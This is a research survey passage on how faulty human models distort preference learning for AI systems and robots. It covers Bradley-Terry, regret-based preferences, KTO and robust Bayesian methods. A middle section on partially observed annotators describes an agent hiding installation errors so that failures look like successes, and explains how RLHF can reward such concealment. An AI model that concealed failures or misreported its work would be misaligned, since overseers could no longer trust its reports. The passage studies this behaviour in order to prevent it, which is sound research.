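Assuming too little guessing shrinks the gap and assuming too much widens it. An overestimate of a few percentage points can be enough to remove any limit on its size. The size matters because training rewards high scores but penalises the language model for drifting from its starting point. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) show that the best trade-off multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by exp(gap / penalty weight). With a weight of 1, a gap of 1.8 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 6, a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 20, and an infinite gap eliminates the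 other answer. A real reward model gives finite gaps, but assuming too much guessing still pushes them towards infinity.

The crude model is not always the safe one, because annotators can be less attentive to some kinds of answer than to others. Suppose a thorough answer is worth 3, a brief one 2 and a poor one 0, and annotators only compare the first two with the poor one. They read the brief answer properly but guess in 60 per cent of the comparisons that involve the thorough one. They then pick the thorough answer over the poor one 68 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model therefore scores the thorough answer at 0.76, well below the brief answer's 2, and more labels of the same kind would only make this wrong order look more certain.

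### Judging decisions rather than outcomes

When people compare stretches of an agent's behaviour, such as a minute of driving, researchers usually assume that they prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. One car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. Another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher partial return because only the second has been penalised so far, but most people would prefer the second.

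Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge how far each stretch departs from the best possible decisions. The regret of one step is V(s) − Q(s, a), the value of the state minus the value of the action taken there. Summing over steps gives the regret of the whole stretch, and

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A))).

They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind are enough to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. Preferences based on partial return do not guarantee this. If an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, changing the loss to a gain of 1 point leaves all comparisons between stretches of equal length unchanged, but the best plan is now to avoid the goal for ever.

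To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers the points in a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss, which means that they gave the volunteers' choices a typical probability of 57, 54 and 50 per cent. Regret predicted people better, but neither model predicted them well. Both models led to near-optimal driving with a lot of data, and regret did so more often with less. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs purely to help it. Without those pairs, partial return did worse than a policy that moves at random.

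The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision and will prefer it even when a bad one happens to turn out better. Suppose people prefer a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket to a clip of someone keeping the money. A machine using the regret model will conclude that buying the ticket was wise, and if it knows the odds, it will infer far too high a value for the prize. A machine using the partial return model would correctly infer that winning is better than not playing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the opposite mistake, in which people judge decisions but the machine assumes they are comparing sums of reward. The machine then treats a step's advantage, the negative of its regret, as though it were the reward.

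This dispute has mattered little for chat assistants so far, because annotators mostly compare single answers, and the two models are almost the same for a single step. It should matter more when annotators compare long sequences of actions by an AI agent.

### Good and bad answers with unequal weight

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. An answer's reward, written r below, is the log of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, and DPO fits these rewards to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, keeps this reward but replaces the formula with one modelled on prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Kwon and colleagues used for their cup-stacking robot. For KTO, annotators mark each answer as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing answers.

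*SLIME* (2026), which proposes a later training method, sets out the loss for each answer as follows, where σ is the logistic function:

desirable answer: w₁ × (1 − σ(beta × (r − z)))

undesirable answer: w₂ × σ(beta × (r − z)).

The reference point z corresponds to the status quo in prospect theory, against which people measure gains and losses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) defines z in terms of the model's average KL divergence from its starting point. The two weights let bad answers count for more than good ones, as they would for a loss-averse person.

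The S-shape of σ also means that the model learns little from labels that strongly contradict its current estimate. When an answer is marked desirable but beta × (r − z) is −5, the slope of the KTO loss is about 0.007. A DPO comparison that is wrong by the same margin has a slope of about 0.99, roughly 150 times as steep. KTO's small slope limits the harm from a mistaken label, but it also means the model hardly learns from a correct label when its own estimate is badly wrong.

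In its experiments, *KTO* did as well as or better than methods that learn from comparisons, even though a mark on a single answer seems to carry less information. The paper takes this as a sign that such training losses work partly because they reflect human biases. But the experiments measured the quality of the trained assistants, not whether annotators weigh losses against gains as the formula assumes. *SLIME* points out that developers can also use the weights to compensate for a dataset with far more undesirable answers than desirable ones, and weights chosen that way are not an estimate of anyone's loss aversion. *KTO* concludes that no single training loss is best everywhere.

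### Annotators who want different things

A single score per answer also hides disagreement between annotators. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer an answer with a joke to a plain one by 1 unit, while the other 30 per cent find the joke offensive and prefer the plain answer by 10 units. If everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the joke wins 51 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score, although it leaves people worse off by 2.3 units on average.

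*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) responds by estimating a range of scores for each answer. In its simpler version, each answer has a mean and a spread, and

P(A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If comparisons with other answers reveal a wide spread for the joke, a developer can see that it divides people. The mean can still mislead, however. A normal distribution is symmetric, so an answer that wins 51 per cent of the time always gets the higher mean, whatever the spread. The people in this example are far from symmetric, with many mild fans and a few strong critics, and here the richer model ranks the answers just as wrongly as the crude one.

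The model of spreads in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also drew on extra labels for individual answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a good reason to collect more than comparisons. It argues that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal whether a split vote comes from firm disagreement, shared uncertainty or people who had no preference but had to pick. A better estimator does not help, because the data do not contain that information. The paper treats repeated questions to the same annotator as a separate source of evidence. The figures below show what repeated questions can add when 60 per cent of votes go to answer A.

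| The people behind the vote | How often someone gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 52% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 100% |
| 20% always pick A, the rest toss a coin | 60% |
| Half pick A with probability 0.8, half with probability 0.4 | 60% |

One repeat separates the first two groups from each other and from the rest, but not the third from the fourth. That last distinction matters because an assistant that gives everyone answer A does no harm if the remaining 80 per cent don't mind, but fails many people if some of them lean towards B.

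In a related result, Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise choices cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The population splits evenly on every pair, as it would if all six orders were equally common. Full rankings would show that B always comes in the middle.

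When annotators disagree, there can be no set of scores that fits their combined preferences. If a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, although every annotator is consistent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a more detailed reward model exposes more of these cycles. They split the model's excess loss into two parts, one from distinctions the model cannot make and one from preferences that no scores can fit. Adding features tends to reduce the first part and increase the second. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate number of features was often best.

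The best size was probably intermediate because data and training were limited, which is the trade-off between bias and variance again. With unlimited data and perfect training, extra features could not raise a model's total loss, because the model could give them zero weight.

### Annotators who cannot see everything

Annotators often judge work they have only partly seen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an annotator who fills in the rest with beliefs:

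perceived value = Σ P(what happened, given what the annotator saw) × value of what happened.

The annotator then compares the perceived values and chooses with some noise. For example, an agent might be installing software, where success is worth 5 and failure −5. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves the same clean log as a successful one. An annotator who sees this log and thinks success is 90 per cent likely gives it a perceived value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. A Bradley-Terry model fitted on the assumption that the annotator saw everything will score a concealed failure at 4, and training will teach the agent to conceal its failures.

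Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ordinary RLHF must lead to such inflated appearances or to the opposite fault, an agent that sacrifices results to make its good work visible. Modelling the annotator's beliefs can help, but it doesn't always determine the values. For example, a perceived value of 4 fits a success worth 5 and a concealed failure worth −5 as well as it fits both being worth 4.

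Errors in the belief model can be just as damaging as leaving it out. Suppose the machine has learned from fully observed runs that success is worth 5, but its model assumes the annotator trusts a clean log only 60 per cent of the time. To explain a perceived value of 4, it solves 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × x = 4 and infers that a concealed failure is worth 2.5. It therefore assigns a positive value to hiding errors, even though it has modelled the annotator's ignorance.

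Lang and Forré (2025) address this weakness in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They analyse when the ambiguity disappears and show that the machine may not need the exact belief model, as long as the one it uses is broad enough to cover the true one. They propose building such models from large pretrained networks. The argument is theoretical, and its usefulness depends on whether those networks represent the things annotators form beliefs about.

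### Annotators who don't look closely

An annotator may have all the evidence on the screen and still miss what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives each comparison its own attention multiplier and a default, which covers habits such as preferring the longer answer:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

A near-even vote can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way few people noticed. If attention is the same everywhere and defaults are zero, Bradley-Terry only rescales the values. Otherwise it can get the order wrong even when the majority is right about every pair, as in an example of Xing's with three answers worth 2, 1 and 0:

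| Pair | True gap | Attention | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first because it ranks answers like a Borda count, by how often each one beats the others overall. Dong and colleagues trace this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. If each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent. B wins more often because its advantage over C is easy to see.

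The votes cannot determine the separate parts of Xing's formula if it is fitted in place of Bradley-Terry. A 60 per cent vote for A has log-odds of 0.4. This fits a gap of 0.4 with full attention (a multiplier of 1), or a gap of 4 with a multiplier of 0.1. It also fits a default of 0.9 in favour of A and a gap of −0.5, in which case B is better. A designer who guesses the attention or the default wrongly can get any of these results. Low attention also increases the number of labels needed. With a gap of 3 and no default, deciding which answer is better with at most a 5 per cent chance of error takes at least 36 labels when the multiplier is 0.1, and at least 3,600 when it is 0.01.

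Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds, against an average of 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). The excess over chance was largest for coding questions. Xing notes that limited attention may not be the cause, since mixing different people and questions also produces cycles.

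The effect is also small. Xing estimates the real misfit at about 0.0013 bits per comparison, so single scores describe these pooled votes very well. This supports using the scores to predict votes, but it is weaker evidence about what they mean, because a consistent habit such as favouring concise answers creates no cycles. The Bradley-Terry model fits such a habit perfectly, so its scores include the habit as if it were value.

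### Choices that people do not remember making

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators know what they chose. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

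Wu recorded the choices before making the swaps, so the 91 per cent figure does not mean that 91 per cent of labels are wrong. A designer who used it as a guessing rate would make a serious mistake, because the model at the start of this section would then allow no majority above 54.5 per cent, and any larger majority would imply an infinite gap. The experiment does establish that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference.

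To test the effect of unstable labels, Wu trained reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 16 per cent of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model needed 33 per cent for the same drop. The share of pairs that the models ranked correctly hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were reversed.

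The guessing formula predicts this result, which Wu presents as a hidden failure. Reversing a share of labels at random has the same effect as replacing twice that share with guesses, so it shrinks every inferred gap without changing the order. A true gap of 3 is inferred at half its size when 15 per cent of labels are reversed, while very small gaps are halved at 25 per cent. The small model's result falls within that range, and the larger model held up better than the formula predicts.

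Errors that depend on the answers are worse. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, almost none of the signal survived, whereas reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left much of it intact. Wu reversed every pair in each group, which is harsher than anything tired annotators would produce, but people are least sure of their choices when pairs are close.

Researchers who replace annotators with language models still need a model of the judge. In calm conversations, nine of fifteen models almost always objected when Wu attributed the wrong choice to them. One of these nine accepted the false attribution 52 per cent of the time when its earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation. The typical model changed a correctly attributed choice 91 per cent of the time under explicit social pressure to do so.

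### Changing the annotators instead

A designer can also try to make people behave more like the model. One way is to pay for effort. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study annotators who check an AI's suggested labels. These tasks have a right answer, unlike most comparisons, but the annotator's temptation is the same. If the AI errs with probability p and an annotator who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e), the final label is correct with probability

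1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

As the AI improves, checking adds less to accuracy, so paying for accuracy stops working. Yin and colleagues prove that the payment required grows without limit under any scheme based only on accuracy. In their simple case, q(e) = e and effort costs e²/2, so an annotator paid R per correct label chooses effort p × R, where p is the AI's error rate. To get half effort, the designer must pay 5 units per correct label when the AI errs 10 per cent of the time, and 50 units when it errs 1 per cent of the time.

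The proposed remedy is to plant errors in a share ρ of the AI's suggestions and pay a bonus b for each planted error corrected. Effort is then ρ × b, however good the AI is. With errors planted in 10 per cent of tasks, a bonus of 5 produces half of full effort and costs an average of 0.25 units per task.

This scheme relies on a model of how people respond to money. Yin and colleagues tested what happens when that model is wrong by simulating annotators who made only 25 to 75 per cent of the effort the designer expected. The method still gave narrower confidence intervals than methods that ignored strategic behaviour, and Yin and colleagues conclude that an imperfect behavioural model is better than none.

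That conclusion calls for caution because the simulated annotators differed from the model only in the strength of their response, and Chan and colleagues had already found that modeling the right kind of bias often helps even when its strength is wrong. A narrow interval can also be centered on the wrong value. The method scales up corrections by dividing them by the expected catch rate. If annotators catch only half as many errors as the designer assumes, half of the AI's average error stays in the estimate, no matter how many labels the designer buys.

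The other way is to teach people the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game to steer volunteers towards either regret or partial return. Showing them the regret or partial return beside each path worked for both models but, unlike the other methods, it requires already knowing the reward function.

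| Method | Volunteers per group | Moved choices towards partial return? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| A reworded question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

People trained to use partial return made choices in the same game that fitted the model much better than untrained people's choices did, but the machine learned worse reward functions from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness Knox and colleagues had identified, which is that partial return can leave the right policy undetermined. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards, which contradicts their own summary of results.) So a model of people can be accurate because they have learned to follow it, and still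 be a bad basis for inference.

Changing the question takes less effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return, and the machine learned better rewards from the answers. The effects are hard to control, though. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to promote a third model, based on the change in expected return, moved people significantly towards regret instead. With nine or ten volunteers per group, the smaller effects could easily be due to chance. The method also assumes that new wording changes only how people express their goals, and nobody can check this when the goals are unknown.

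### What current practice can show

Raheja and Pochhi compare seven training methods, four of which assume the Bradley-Terry model, including DPO and the original form of RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi consider both of the model's main assumptions, a single reward function and consistent ordering, to be false of real annotators. The success of assistants trained this way shows that the model recovers enough of people's preferences to improve answers, but not how far the inferred scores are from what people want, or whether the remaining faults come from the Bradley-Terry model, the labels or the training.

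Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons they have held back, which measures how well it predicts annotators' choices. If annotators favour long answers or overlook the same kind of error, the held-back data will share that habit, and a model that copies it will score well. Wu tried a more direct check, using reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the training labels were reversed, which left no information in them, the reward model's scores for its own picks still rose as the number of answers grew. A second reward model, trained on unaltered labels, rated those picks no higher than random ones. But this second model was also trained on human comparisons, so it would not have detected a mistake that most of the original annotators made.

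## Methods that hedge against a wrong human model

A designer who distrusts every available human model can reduce reliance on any one of them. The machine can learn less from behaviour that its model cannot explain, discount all evidence by a fixed amount, or use several human models before it acts. Designers can also fit the model to cases where they know the goal, and the machine can ask the person about their goal. Most of these methods make the machine more cautious, but a machine that learns too little from people may ignore a correction it should have obeyed.

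### Learning less from unexplained behaviour

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and the person next to it pushes the arm away from their body. The robot tracks the cup's height above the table but not its own distance from people. The push happens to lower the cup, so a robot using a standard learning method concludes that the person wants the cup lower. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this mistake in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), and extended it from corrections to demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020).

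Their method assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who wanted a lower cup would have pushed straight down. The robot therefore compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have lowered the cup by the same amount, and estimates

beta = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is how much they mind the effort. Take k = 2 and λ = 1. A push of 3 units downwards and half a unit sideways gives a beta of 4. If the sideways force is 4 units, beta falls to 0.06, because most of the effort went into something the robot doesn't track.

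The robot then calculates w, the probability that the person was correcting something it tracks, and updates its penalty on each feature of its path:

new penalty = old penalty − α × w × (feature after the push − feature before).

The number α sets the step size. If α is 0.1 and the push lowers the height feature by 5 units, the standard method, which always sets w to 1, raises the penalty on height by 0.5. With w at 0.1, the penalty rises by only 0.05.

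Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm in four tasks. In two tasks they corrected a feature that the robot tracked, and in the other two a feature that it didn't. When the robot didn't track the feature, estimating beta brought its path significantly closer to the desired one than the standard method did (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot tracked the feature, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991).

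The method fails when a wrong goal happens to fit the person's behavior. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping the cup away from their body, a distance the robot did not track. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The more goals a robot can consider, the more often a wrong one will fit by accident. A systematic bias can mislead the robot in the same way, since a myopic person who always takes the nearer prize looks like someone who reliably prefers it.

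The robot also can't determine from a low beta whether its list of goals or its model of the person is wrong. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the best path by the robot's measure went down at once. This goal was on the robot's list, but the robot still treated single demonstrations as poor evidence for it. With a correct model of how people move, it would have made full use of those demonstrations.

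Even when the method works, the person who pushed the arm away still has a robot that comes too close. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask, dismiss the correction, or plan with its uncertainty in mind. Dismissing it is dangerous if the person was protecting themselves. The formula can make this worse, because doubling the force of a push in the same direction roughly quarters the estimated beta, so an urgent shove may look less meaningful than a gentle one. (A larger change in the tracked features can offset this, since it also affects w.)

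### Weakening all the evidence

A machine can also discount everything it sees, whether or not its model explains it. It raises the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour given a goal, to a power η between 0 and 1:

new belief ∝ old belief × likelihood^η.

Statisticians call a posterior adjusted by η a tempered posterior. Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the machine with its prior. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, keeping the prior was sometimes better than learning from a badly modelled person.

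Suppose the robot is deciding whether the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop, and the person's push is 16 times as likely if they do as if they don't. Raising the likelihoods to the power of 1/2 reduces this ratio to 4.

| Power | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the robot began at 50% | Belief if the robot began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 1/4 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
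| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |

Tempering changes the confidence of the robot that began at 50 per cent, but not its conclusion. After tempering, the robot that began at 10 per cent would ignore a valid correction if it acted on the likelier goal. The literal robot's inference ceiling in the block game had the same effect, because the person could not overcome a strong prior. The robot can reduce this danger by considering the stakes. If a spill on the laptop is five times as bad as a detour, the robot should take the detour whenever its belief exceeds 20 per cent, so its belief of 31 per cent is enough.

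Tempering leaves the best-fitting reward gap unchanged and only increases the uncertainty around it, so it protects against overconfidence but does not correct a biased estimate. Assuming a noisier person does change the estimate, since halving beta doubles the reward gap that the machine infers from the same choices.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a reason for choosing a particular power. Their machine assumes that its observations are only close to data that the model could have produced. With n observations, this leads approximately to a power of

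1 / (1 + n/α),

where a smaller α allows for a larger error in the model. However much data arrives, the machine never learns more than it would from α observations under Bayes' rule. In their example, an experimenter tests whether a coin is fair but expects recording errors to shift the results by about 2 percentage points, which gives an α of 1,250. If 51 per cent of recorded tosses are heads, ordinary Bayesian inference eventually rejects the fair coin, while the coarsened version keeps favouring it. At 56 per cent, both reject it.

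The same limit can contain the effect of an error in a human model. Suppose a wrong model makes each action favour the wrong goal by an average factor of 1.01. After 1,000 actions, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 21,000 to 1 for that goal. With an α of 100, the odds never exceed 2.7 to 1. The same cap applies if the model is right and each action favours the correct goal by a factor of 1.01. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that their method leaves beliefs too spread out when the model is better than expected. Li, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, add that coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple situations.

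### Using several human models at once

If a designer can't decide between two human models, the machine can use both. It gives each model a weight, updates the weights according to how well each model predicts the behaviour, and takes a weighted average of their conclusions about the goal. If one model is correct and the behaviour distinguishes it from the other, the weight shifts to that model and the machine eventually gets the full benefit of using it. This method requires more computation and slows learning at the start.

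Sometimes a person's behaviour fits two models equally well. Someone who picks A over B nine times in ten could have a beta of 1 and a reward gap of 2.2, or a beta of 0.5 and a gap of 4.4. If supplying A also lowers their reward by 3 units, A is the better choice only under the second model.

| Action | Net gain if beta is 1 | Net gain if beta is 0.5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
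| Supply A | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Supply B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that averages over the models with equal weights supplies A, and one that maximizes the worst-case outcome supplies B. The cautious machine gives up a gain of 1.4 if the second model is right. Its choice depends heavily on which models the designer includes, since one implausible model can determine the worst case. If the designer's list includes models of people who pursue the opposite of what they want, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies, and no policy can guarantee regret below half the worst possible.

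Averaging fails when all the models share an error. Suppose someone walks past a café because they wrongly believe it is closed. The machine averages over ten discount rates and five noise levels, but all fifty models assume that the person knows the opening hours. Under every model, the walk is evidence that the person doesn't want to go in, and further walks strengthen that evidence.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show how badly an error shared by every model can distort an average. They generated data with half of the points exactly on a flat line and the other half scattered around it. Their models were curves of varying complexity, including the flat line, and each assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. As data accumulated, Bayesian averaging put most of its weight on increasingly complicated curves. The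 points exactly on the line caused this failure because no model allowed for them, even though they should have made the problem easier.

Their remedy is tempering, using a method called SafeBayes to choose the power from the data. In one test with 100 points, it chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well, whereas ordinary averaging overfitted. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did almost as well as Bayes' rule. But in the test where averaging overfitted, the model closest to the data also had the right line. The human model that best predicts behaviour may have the wrong goal, and tempering would not reveal that.

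Averaging can also give more weight to a model that predicts behaviour better but is worse for inferring goals. Of the two earlier models of tea and coffee drinkers, one was accurate about humming and the other about which cupboard people open. After observing ten people for one morning each, without knowing their goals, the averaging machine would typically favour the humming model by about 40 to 1, even though the cupboard model is the better guide to what people want.

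Worst-case reasoning and tempering are closely related. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who can change how the data are generated, but only within a fixed KL divergence of the assumed model. They prove that the best response to this adversary is a tempered posterior, with a lower power when the adversary has more freedom. In one simulation, an experimenter compared the success rates of two options using 100 subjects whose results varied more than the model allowed. The average error was 0.106 with Bayes' rule and 0.071 with a power of 0.147. With a power of 0.011 it was 0.120, worse than with no tempering.

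### Fitting the model to known goals

The methods so far limit the damage from a wrong human model but do not make the model better at recovering goals. Designers can improve it by fitting it to examples where the true goals are known, maximising the probability it gives to those goals (Milli and Dragan's inferential likelihood).

In principle, this approach keeps the full benefit of a correct rich model, because no other model can do better on average when the prior is also correct. Its main drawback is that it needs labelled data. For the tea and coffee drinkers, a designer would need about 73 people with known goals before the cupboard model's advantage in recovering goals was typically more than two standard errors above zero.

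Bobu and colleagues trained only a small part of their method this way and did not fit the whole human model to recover goals. To learn how beta relates to w, they told 12 other volunteers which feature to correct and recorded one push per instruction. They knew the purpose of each push, so they could measure which values of beta came from corrections the robot should be able to explain.

A model fitted in this way may also depend on the mix of goals in the examples. In Milli and Dragan's kitchen example, the model that gave better inferences exaggerated one clue, which helped only because the machine underestimated how many people wanted coffee. Fitting for inference favors errors that happen to offset each other in this way, and the benefit disappears when the machine is used with people who have different tastes. People may also behave differently when an experimenter assigns their goal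 than when they pursue their own.

### Asking the person

Asking can replace a guess about the human model with new evidence, but the machine has to choose its questions, and it normally uses the same doubtful model to do so. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model then does harm twice, by selecting poor data and by misreading them. They divide the squared prediction error into three parts:

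error = (b − t)² + (f − b)² + 2 × (b − t) × (f − b),

averaged over the situations that matter. Here t is the truth, b is the prediction of the best model available, and f is the prediction of the model after learning. The last part is negative when the error from limited data pulls against the error built into the model. If b is 2 units too high and f is 1 unit below b, the three parts are 4, 1 and −4, and the total is 1. If f is 1 unit above b, the total is 9.

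Tang and colleagues therefore select questions that are informative, resemble the situations the machine will face, and are likely to produce errors that cancel. In their experiments, this worked better than selecting for informativeness alone. Changing how the machine updates its beliefs can also help. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that question selection with a more robust update matched the standard method when the model was right and tended to beat it when the model was wrong. Neither result is about inferring people's goals, where a question can improve predictions without revealing what anyone wants.

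Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, apply questions directly to a gap in the human model. If someone's demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The researchers give each feature its own beta:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ beta_i × weight_i × feature_i).

When beta_i is close to zero, every value of weight_i fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them, names those features and asks for new demonstrations. Without that request, this richer model would be risky, because it could explain anything the person seems not to care about as something they weren't attending to.

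In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers replace the new demonstrations with comparisons between two paths. The robot keeps its beliefs about well-taught features, discards those about neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model classifies as irrelevant have weights near zero. In simulations, the reward from the learned goals was 13.0 per cent higher than with standard question selection after five questions, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. In a study with 12 people, the result improved significantly both when the robot discarded its beliefs about neglected features and when people were told which feature to focus on.

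Focusing people's attention has drawbacks, however. When one feature had been neglected, the simulated robots that directed attention to it improved at first and then got worse with more questions, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The robot can also discard a correct belief. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it started from a worse estimate and needed several answers to recover. The study with real people did not test the effect of such mistakes, because the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected.
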